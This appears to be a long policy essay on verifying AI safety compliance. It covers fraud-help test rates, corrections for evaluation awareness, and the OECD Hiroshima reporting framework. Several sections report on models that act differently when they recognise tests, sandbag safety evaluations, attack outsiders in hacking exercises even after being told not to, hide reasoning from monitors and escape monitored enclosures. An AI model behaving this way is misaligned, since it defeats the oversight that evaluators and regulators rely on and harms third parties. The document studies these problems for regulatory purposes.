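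The AI auditors will not necessarily invent results. A large firm with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a Gujarati auditor who charged a few hundred dollars, and the six companies attract far more scrutiny than a textile plant. But the AI auditors have the same reason to be lenient, because the company they audit can hire somebody else next year.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could do the job, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Developers also have good security reasons to limit how many outsiders get access. Central payment is simpler. Companies could pay into a fund, and the government's task force could choose the auditor from a short list.

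Backchecks should be easier for AI than they were for pollution, because a second tester can resend the same requests at little cost if the developer keeps the tested version available. Suppose an auditor reports that the model helped with 2% of the 200 fraud requests when the true rate is 10%. A second tester repeats 40 of the requests, chosen at random, and flags the report if three or more get usable help. This check would catch the false report about 78% of the time, and would wrongly flag an accurate report of 2% about 5% of the time. Repeating all 200 requests would make both errors rare and, for a chatbot, would cost very little more.

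## When the model behaves differently under test

A second tester can catch an auditor who invented results by resending the same requests. But if the chatbot recognises the requests as a test, it may behave equally well for both testers, and the repeat won't show how it behaves otherwise. Volkswagen's cars could detect laboratory emissions tests only because engineers had written software to do it, and investigators could look for that software. A language model can learn to recognise tests through ordinary training, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests. Its developer may not want this or know about it, so an inspector who searched the company's code and emails for evidence of cheating would find none.

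Suppose a chatbot helps with 1% of fraud requests in a test and 4% in real use. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Awareness affects the score only if it changes the model's behavior, as when the chatbot refuses a tester something it would have given a customer.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a task than it could. It mainly threatens capability tests, because a model that hides its hacking skill may stay below a threshold that would bring extra duties. In the fraud test, a sandbagging chatbot would agree to write a bank-call script and then write a bad one on purpose.

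The gap may instead arise because customers write longer messages than testers do or use other languages. A tester can check whether suspicion is the cause by keeping the requests identical and removing only the signs of a test. If the rate stays at 1%, it probably isn't.

### How well models recognise tests

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

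That model is now old, and other models have since gained the ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

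A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider that possibility unprompted. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The unprompted figure is more relevant to a compliance metric, although a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

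### The October study of attacks on outsiders

These figures come from a study that followed an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing Mythos 5 on hacking exercises with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

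*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a stated target, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider |
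|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

(Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before the end, so its figure may be too low.)

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop.

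Test awareness alone could explain the fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1% only if Opus 5 recognised about 98% of the scenarios as tests. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognises a test and is otherwise as willing to attack as Mythos 5. If it recognises fewer, something else accounts for part of the fall, and better training is the obvious candidate. The share of scenarios it actually recognises is hard to determine.

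Suspicion does not always improve a model's behaviour. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it still attacked in 32%. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may have no reason for restraint, in which case the test overstates the danger. But if it treats the situation as a test of its conduct, it has an incentive to show restraint.

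Mythos 5 also made the reverse mistake, treating a real person as part of the exercise. In replays of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in three of 25 runs. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. A regulator therefore can't substitute a model's answers, however honest they sound, for a test of its behavior.

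### What the model thinks the test is for

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the less expected direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

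Telling the models only that they were under evaluation made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them the correct objective raised performance substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue past a warning that it would heed in real use.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models what the test was for as well as that it was a test, which may be why it worked. peralice did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

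The evidence on whether models deliberately underperform has changed within a year. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. By November 2026, *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) could cite results in which models showed less ability on tests that seemed to concern safety than on tests that seemed to concern capability. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore weaker evidence than before that the model lacks the capability, and a regulator should want to know how hard the tester tried to get the model's best performance.

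### Correcting the score for recognised tests

If the model recognises some of the test and behaves perfectly there, all its failures come from the rest. Let d be the share of test requests that it recognises, u its failure rate on the others and f the measured rate. Then

$$f = d \times 0 + (1-d)\,u \quad\text{so}\quad u = \frac{f}{1-d}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives usable help on 10 of 1,000 fraud requests. Its measured rate is 1%, which is within the 2% limit. But if it recognised 600 of the requests as tests and refused all of those, the 10 failures came from the other 400. Its failure rate on those 400 is 2.5%, which is over the limit.

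The correction also reduces the sample. With 10 failures in 400 requests, the 95% confidence interval for u runs from about 1.2% to 4.5%, so the verdict is undecided. A perfect score becomes weaker evidence too. No failures in 200 requests normally puts the upper limit at 1.5%, but if the chatbot recognised 60% of them as tests, only the other 80 are informative and the limit rises to about 3.7%.

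The formula assumes that the tester knows d. With the same measured rate of 1%, a d of 40% gives 1.7%, a pass, and a d of 80% gives 5%. It also assumes perfect behaviour on recognised requests, which the OpenAI results contradict for some agents. If a is the failure rate on recognised requests, the general version is

$$u = \frac{f - d\,a}{1-d}$$

| Behaviour on the 600 recognised requests | Failures there | Failures on the other 400 | Rate on the other 400 |
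|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 0 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Helps as often as elsewhere | 6 | 4 | 1% |
| Helps more often than elsewhere | 9 | 1 | 0.25% |

A score of 1% is compatible with all three rows, so a tester who knows d but not a cannot tell whether to correct the score up or down.

The last assumption, that real use resembles the unrecognised requests, may be wrong. Blatant requests for a fake invoice may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. The remaining 400 would then be harder to refuse than what fraudsters usually send, and 2.5% would be too high. Models also sometimes suspect a test in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. A share that small would hardly affect the result, but fraud requests look more like test questions than office work does, so the share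 among them could be much larger.

### Why recognition is getting harder to measure

The simplest way to estimate d is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and count the mentions of testing. AISI's December 2026 report suggests this will work less well in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

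*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also suspect it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and has no figure for ordinary use.

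AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated enclosures while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this enclosure, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs there. Anyone setting a pass mark would have to specify which percentage it limits. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

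Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test in the internal numerical activity that produces its answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used such readings on transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. In the formula's terms, Anthropic has published something like d but not a.

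Researchers can get some evidence of how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This would be expected if recognising the test had been restraining it, though suppressing the features may also have affected its behaviour in other ways. Outsiders usually can't repeat such experiments because they lack access to the model's internals.

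### Making tests more like real use

A tester can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. This may be fairly easy for chatbots, since the tester only has to write a realistic message, such as a request for help with fraud. Testing an agent also requires convincing files, websites and colleagues. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July replays because the model too often identified them as possible simulations. Connecting the test to the real internet would solve that problem, but a test connected this way let Mythos 5 reach a stranger's project.

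A test's realism is also hard to verify. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that every measure of test awareness, including readings of internal states, needs data from real use to show that it works. A tester who has only test data cannot know what the model does when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

OpenAI therefore starts from real use. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes recent customer conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and lets a new model continue. This makes the requests realistic, but they come from people who were using an older model, so they may miss frauds that only the new one makes possible. If one conversation in 10,000 involves fraud, finding the 1,300 requests needed for a reasonably fair test of the 2% limit would take 13 million conversations. The company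 would therefore have to search for suitable ones, and might overlook the subtle cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that privacy generally keeps such conversations from outside evaluators, which leaves the best evidence with the company being tested.

Testers don't need a perfectly realistic test if they compare the model's behaviour at different levels of suspicion. They can send the same requests with no mention of testing, with a statement that this is a test, and with a statement that this is a test of fraud. If the failure rate barely changes, the model's recognising the test matters less, and the original score is easier to trust. A large change is a warning even if the failure rate stays within the required limit in every version. Sorting existing transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test takes less work but is less reliable, because the requests that arouse suspicion may differ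 in other ways from those that don't.

### What to report beside the score

A regulator could require developers to publish these comparisons with the score. The figures below are invented and continue the example of 10 failures in 1,000 requests.

| Item | Fraud example |
|---|---|
| Signs of recognition, and the method used to find them | 60% of requests, from full reasoning text and internal readings |
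| Failures with and without those signs | 0 of 600, and 10 of 400 |
| Failure rate when the tester states the purpose of the test | 0.2% |
| Failure rate on fraud requests from real conversations, and who chose them | 2.3%, chosen by an outside auditor |
| Conditions of the test | Released version, usual safeguards on, refusals included in the total |

The regulator has good reason to doubt the 1% figure, because the rate falls when the chatbot can identify the test's purpose, and the rate in the sample from real use is close to the corrected figure of 2.5%.

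Developers should not be the only ones to measure test recognition. If the regulator applies the pass mark to the corrected rate, a developer that finds more recognition gets a worse result, so it has an incentive to look less carefully. It could also train the chatbot to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the reported d without changing the chatbot's behaviour. An outside tester with access to the full reasoning and the internal readings could check for this, and the regulator could treat the corrected rate as unknown if a developer refuses that access.

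## How the G7 Hiroshima Process and the OECD framework check compliance

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7's programme on advanced AI, developers answer a questionnaire about their safety work. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. Developers may leave out measured failure rates, although a tester can correct a failure rate only if somebody has measured it.

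### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading fast. G7 ministers adopted two sets of guidance that December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The International Guiding Principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct gives developers more detailed advice in 11 actions. The table below paraphrases the actions and shows which sections of the OECD's current questionnaire cover each one.

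| Action | What the Code asks developers to do | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1, 2, 6 |
| 2 | Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | 2, 4 |
| 3 | Publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for | 3 |
| 4 | Share information about risks and report incidents | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
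| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | 1, 2 |
| 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | 5, 6 |
| 8 | Give priority to research that reduces risks | 6 |
| 9 | Give priority to systems that address world problems such as climate change and disease | 7 |
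| 10 | Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 11 | Control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property | 2, 3, 4 |

The Code sets no thresholds for compliance. The fraud requirement would come under actions 1 and 2, and each developer would decide which measures were enough.

In a declaration at Trento in March 2024, the G7 promised to develop a way of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Most were open-ended, and the OECD set no page limit or format. One question began "Are quantitative and/or qualitative risk evaluation metrics used" but also covered caveats, who could report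 incidents and rewards for reporting them, so a company could answer at length while saying very little about its metrics.

### Tick-boxes and thresholds in version 2.0

The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in late May 2026. It has 31 numbered questions, with more than 40 lettered sub-questions. Symbols show which questions suit model developers, companies that build applications on a model, or deployers, who put the applications to use.

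Many questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description. Question 2, on how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, lists 17 practices to tick, including internal red teaming, public benchmarks and "standard metrics" such as the frequency of a problem. Ticking a box shows that an organisation uses benchmarks but not how its models scored. The old question about metrics and their caveats is no longer a separate question. Caveats are now one item in question 2A's long list of things to mention when describing how the organisation decides to release a system.

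Most questions also have a field marked "Tools used / Metrics used". The OECD asks organisations to fill it with entries from its online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics, or to suggest new ones. A developer could name a metric there, such as "share of fraud requests that receive usable help", without reporting the figure. The field appears even after questions with no obvious metric, such as whether the organisation publishes a privacy policy.

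Question 1A comes closest to the risk tolerances and capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss. The question is how organisations "define thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The OECD explains in a note that a threshold may be a level of capability or a severity of harm. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision process instead. Organisations don't have to give a numerical value, so the developer in the fraud example could answer that a model's risk is unreasonable if the model gives "meaningful help" to fraudsters.

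### What the Secretariat checks

The OECD's Secretariat, its permanent staff, runs the framework. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. It may ask for further information, which stays private. The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

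An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire appears on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The Secretariat checks compliance with the questionnaire, but nobody checks compliance with the Code itself. The OECD states that the listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. It also states, above its public list of reports, that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a developer cannot use its report as proof that it meets the EU's AI Act.

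The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without reporting or ignores a request for more information. It may also delist one that has given false information or acted inconsistently with its own report. Only this last ground relates to safety. The Secretariat does not look for such cases, so a journalist, a former employee or a regulator would have to find them.

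Even the annual deadline seems to be loose. By late November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not done so again, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, and each had let more than a year go by. (Another of the nine, TELUS Digital, belongs to the Canadian company TELUS, which did report.)

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses reports from 20 organisations. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. But nobody had verified the reports, so the analysis shows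 only that larger firms describe more advanced practices, which may partly be because they have more staff to write the descriptions.

Bogen and colleagues, from two Washington research organisations (the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology), went further. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for AI companies and civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI policy than most people. Even so, about half said they knew of the framework but not in detail.

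Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one member of the team had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. The study discloses both facts, and its findings do not particularly favor large developers.

The reports were difficult to compare because they varied in length and two answers to the same question could be about quite different things. The shortest, at 9 pages, came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers.

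Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so outsiders could not judge whether the programmes worked. Most also failed to clearly distinguish existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. In such a report, "we test our chatbots for fraud" might refer to a test the company runs every week or one it hopes to start next year.

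Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" When asked about privacy, companies tended to reply that they had privacy policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or stopped a model from revealing them. The framework encouraged broad descriptions because its purpose was to document approaches rather than evaluate them.

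Companies also differed in how much they disclosed. Some large model developers gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own publications, although they had the capacity to answer fully and faced the most public scrutiny. Telecommunications companies explained how they fitted AI into their existing risk management, but wrote little about dangers specific to the most advanced models. A few small firms mixed useful answers with advertising.

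The study provides less evidence on whether reporting makes anyone safer. The survey included a question for organisations that had filed a report about whether doing so had helped change their policies, but the published findings omit how many answered yes.

### Two companies answer the same questions

Anthropic and OpenAI filed their first reports on the same day, 15 April 2025. Both companies train frontier models and run public chatbots, so differences between their answers are due more to the companies' choices than to their line of business. The table compares Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on four questions.

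| Question, shortened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How do you define and classify risks? | Refers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a website | Models with a "High" capability score need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with a "Critical" score need them before further development. The company also compares risks with "defined risk thresholds". |
| How do you test whether a model is ready to leave development? | Refers to another section of the site | Human and automated red teaming. More than 100 outsiders, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o. |
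| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you use risk metrics, and with what caveats? | Refers to two sections of the site | Counts how often its systems flag outputs, scores the quality of outputs and compares performance across demographic groups. Some harms resist measurement, and scores may go out of date as models change. |

OpenAI's answers are more useful to someone who reads only the report, because OpenAI names kinds of metric and admits real limitations. But it doesn't disclose how often its systems flagged an output or what the thresholds are. The figures for GPT-4o measure the effort put into testing, and a developer could recruit 100 testers without acting on anything they found.

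In 32 of its 39 answers, Anthropic only links to other pages. Those pages may contain more information than OpenAI's summary, since Anthropic also links to its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a long document with test results. Linking presumably also saved the company from writing everything twice. But web pages can change, so someone who follows the links in late 2026 may not find what Anthropic had published in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues raise the same concern about reports in general, a third of which used links extensively.

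A reader could not tell from either report whether OpenAI's chatbot met a 2% limit on help with fraud. OpenAI mentions "potential for misuse" among the risks it tracks, but that description would fit whether the chatbot helped with 1% of fraud requests or 40%.

### The objection to ranking

Scoring the reports could make them easier to compare. For a July 2025 University of Tokyo study, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and showed them a sample ranking of reports. The companies objected to the ranking. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary of the study, the interviews also revealed varied reasons for taking part and concern about the trade-off between flexibility and standard answers. The interviews covered only organisations that had chosen to report, so they left out firms that stayed away for fear of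 comparison.

The companies' concern was reasonable, because scoring these reports means scoring what companies write. A scheme that gave a point for each practice mentioned would favour Microsoft's 60 pages over Anthropic's 10, regardless of what either company did to make its models safe. It would also penalise a consultancy that trains no models for saying nothing about training data. Once customers cared about the ranking, companies would hire people to write for it, and the reports would become longer and probably less frank.

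Bogen and colleagues note that firms may also resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. But comparison benefits careful firms, which get little credit for thorough testing if customers cannot tell them from firms that only write good reports. A narrower comparison would answer much of the objection, and could cover only organisations of the same kind and only facts that an outsider can confirm, such as whether a developer has published test results for its current model.

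### The reports under version 2.0

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026) is the first in a series of posts on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. It argues that version 2.0 makes practices easier to compare, because the tick-boxes show how many organisations report a practice and the descriptions show how they carry it out. The OECD will publish a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

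The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December and gives counts for AI agents:

- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.
- 20 of those 26, or 77%, report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in their risk management across a system's life.
- Eight, or 31%, assess the whole system, including the tools, data and memory that an agent can reach, as well as the model itself.

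With the 2025 questionnaire, someone would have had to extract figures like these from free-text answers, and none of the questions mentioned agents. A government could also use the counts as a starting point for finding where guidance is lacking. Six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, and 18 did not describe an assessment of the whole system.

The figures are still counts of procedures, not measures of how agents behave, and nobody has confirmed that the organisations follow those procedures. The figures also can't be generalised to the whole industry, because the 31 organisations chose to report, and firms with procedures to report are more likely to volunteer.

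### The case for the framework

The framework's defenders can point to the range of organisations that use it. By late November 2026 the OECD's list had 35 reports under version 2.0, including reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also from the Paris transport operator RATP, a French legal research company and a preparatory school in South Korea. France had no reports in 2025 and now has ten. Open questions let each organisation describe its own risks, whereas no single numerical test would suit them all, and a test designed for chatbots would be irrelevant to several.

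This also has diplomatic value. The group of governments that support the Hiroshima Process had grown to 57 countries by January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. A company that operates in many of them would prefer to explain its risk management once. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* says that Salesforce, a software company, sees the framework as a way to make AI governance less fragmented and thinks transparency can win business.

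Within a company, writing the report may matter more than the report itself. Legal, security and product teams have to agree on who is responsible for what, and may discover tasks that nobody is responsible for. For instance, the OECD asks in question 2B how an organisation uses incident reports to trigger corrective action. While drafting its answer, the developer in the fraud example might find that its customer support staff receive complaints about scams and never pass them to the safety team. The argument for management-based regulation is the same. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations did use the process to clarify responsibilities, identify gaps and bring existing policies together. This evidence comes mostly from participants' own accounts, and nobody has compared the participating organisations with similar firms that did not take part.

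Small firms can take part without a measurement team, because they can leave out stages of a system's life that don't concern them and describe an informal process where they have no formal threshold. One company with fewer than ten employees told the OECD that it examines which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action". This is a sensible way to assess an agent, and most of the larger organisations did not report doing as much.

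Open questions can also be updated quickly. The OECD added questions on agents 15 months after the first launch, including whether people can interrupt an agent and how an organisation assesses the risks of several agents interacting. It could write these questions without an agreed test of agent safety. Such a test is still a long way off, as the disagreement among existing agent benchmarks shows.

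Peer learning is perhaps the most important part of the case. When companies publish how they define a severe risk or handle an incident, others can copy the better methods, and business customers can ask suppliers why they do less. Over time, companies may adopt the same terms and evaluations, which would give regulators an agreed quantity to measure if they later wanted to set a pass mark. A company that risks no penalty may also be more willing to admit that it lacks a safeguard. Version 2.0 has a box for organisations whose controls on agents are "Not currently implemented".

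The argument from participation has limits. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the original framework had filed a report by the time of the Brookings study. According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it launched. By late November there were 35 reports, some of them from organisations that had already taken part in 2025. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, three of the six signatories of the White House accord, do not appear on the list for either year. Their absence weakens peer learning because they are among the most important peers. Organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the process, such as Indonesia and Nigeria, were also ineligible to submit reports under the first version's rules.

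### How to complete the questionnaire and disclose little

There is usually no metric to game here, but a company can still appear open while disclosing little. The four invented answers below are ways the developer in the fraud example might respond if it had to explain how it tests for misuse.

| Answer | Would it pass the Secretariat's checks? | What outsiders learn about fraud |
|---|---|---|
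| "We apply robust, risk-based safeguards against misuse." | Yes | Nothing |
| A link to the company's safety page | Yes, if the link works | Whatever the page contains on the day they look |
| A tick beside "Internal red teaming" | Yes, if the company also fills in the required descriptions | Employees have attacked some system at some time |
| "The released version gave usable help on 12 of 1,000 fraud requests in March 2026. An outside firm ran the test." | Yes | A rate, the size of the sample and who to ask about it |

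The last answer takes far more work than the others and carries the most risk, yet it earns the same listing. If another tester finds that the chatbot helps with 8% of requests, the developer has apparently given false information, which is a ground for delisting. Nobody can disprove a claim that safeguards are "robust". The framework's only penalty for dishonesty therefore falls mainly on companies that make specific claims, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the first answer.

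Links also let a company change the substance of its answer after submitting it. The OECD publishes the submission in full but not the pages it links to. If the company later weakens its fraud policy and edits its safety page, the report will link to the weaker policy even though the report's own text hasn't changed. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

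Tick-boxes were meant to reduce vagueness, and they do make it harder to avoid a question altogether, but they also set a low bar. For several questions, the OECD invites organisations to tick a practice if it applies to any of their AI technologies or products. A company with 50 products that publishes safety results for one of them can tick the same box as a company that does so for all 50. An average across companies would then measure the share that follow a practice for at least one technology or product.

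Some boxes are easy to tick because they hardly describe safeguards. For example, under measures to promote the lawful use of training data, an organisation can tick that it consults an intellectual property lawyer or that its training makes "non-consumptive use" of the data. The second is closer to an argument a company might make in a copyright dispute than to a protection for authors.

Other boxes describe real safeguards, but a tick doesn't show whether those safeguards work. For example, Question 8 includes "Isolated and secure test environments". A company could tick this in good faith and still have its agents break out, as OpenAI's did in 2026. To be informative, the answer would need to state how often the company had tried to break its own isolation and how often it had succeeded.

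A company can also narrow its report by choosing whether to answer as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and by answering "Not applicable", which many questions allow. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's model could present itself as a deployer and say little about training. The Secretariat does not decide whether that label describes the company's role fairly or is merely convenient.

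Version 2.0 addresses some of the faults that Bogen and colleagues identified four months before its launch. It gives clearer guidance on who should answer what and combines structured questions with open ones. But it has no general way to mark a practice as planned rather than in place, and it has no question about whether anybody has audited the report, which they also recommended disclosing. They suggested adding quantitative measurements too, which would fit naturally in the "Metrics used" field. If the OECD asked for the latest result beside each metric, with the sample size, date and version tested, developers could still decline to give one, but readers would see the blank. Where a developer did give a figure, a customer or a rival could repeat the test.

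## Choosing between numbers, principles and a combination

A company can complete the OECD questionnaire without disclosing any test results, and it can meet a 2% limit on help with fraud without telling anyone how it handles complaints from banks. A regulator's choice between the two approaches therefore also determines which information the public won't get.

Whether a requirement has a number is separate from whether it is binding. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate levels" of robustness is binding but has no number, while China's standard for generative AI services has numbers but is only recommended. Some of the advantages people attribute to numbers come from the requirements being legally binding. A company could ignore a 2% limit in a voluntary code, although customers who saw the test result would know that the company had ignored it.

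### The fraud requirement under both approaches

Suppose one developer has to pass a fraud test in which an outside tester sends its chatbot 1,300 requests and at most 17 replies may be usable. The chatbot gives usable help on 13. Another developer, with a similar chatbot, fills in the OECD questionnaire conscientiously but reports no results.

| What an outsider might ask | After the numerical test | After the OECD report |
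|---|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot help with fraud? | On 1% of the test requests, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.7% | Unknown |
| Is it safer than a rival? | Yes or no, if the rival took the same test and the gap is large enough | Unknown |
| Which frauds worry the developer? | Unknown | Whichever ones it chose to describe |
| What happens when a bank reports a scam? | Unknown | The developer's own account of its procedure |
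| How much money do victims lose? | Unknown | Unknown |

A bank that wants to buy a chatbot would learn more from the test, but a regulator about to write a test might learn more from the report, because the developer may have seen frauds the regulator has never heard of.

### Seven points of comparison

The table compares a numerical rule with a principle that companies report on publicly. It draws partly on Schuett and colleagues' comparison of rules and principles for advanced AI.

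| Point | Numerical rule | Principle with a public report |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High, if everyone takes the same test | Low, because each company chooses what to describe |
| Verification | An outsider can repeat the test | An outsider needs access to the company, and then has to judge whether its measures are adequate |
| Enforceability | Missing the mark is a breach, if somebody checks | The regulator has to argue that the company did too little |
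| Cost | Falls mostly on whoever builds the test | Falls on companies that interpret the principle and on officials who judge each case |
| Speed of revision | Slow if the number is in a statute, fast if only the test requests change | The wording seldom needs to change |
| Participation | Every firm in scope, though firms may dispute the scope | A wide variety of organisations, but only volunteers if the code is voluntary |
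| Gaming | Training on the test, retaking it, stopping just inside the mark | Vague answers, links to pages that can change, promises that use "may" |

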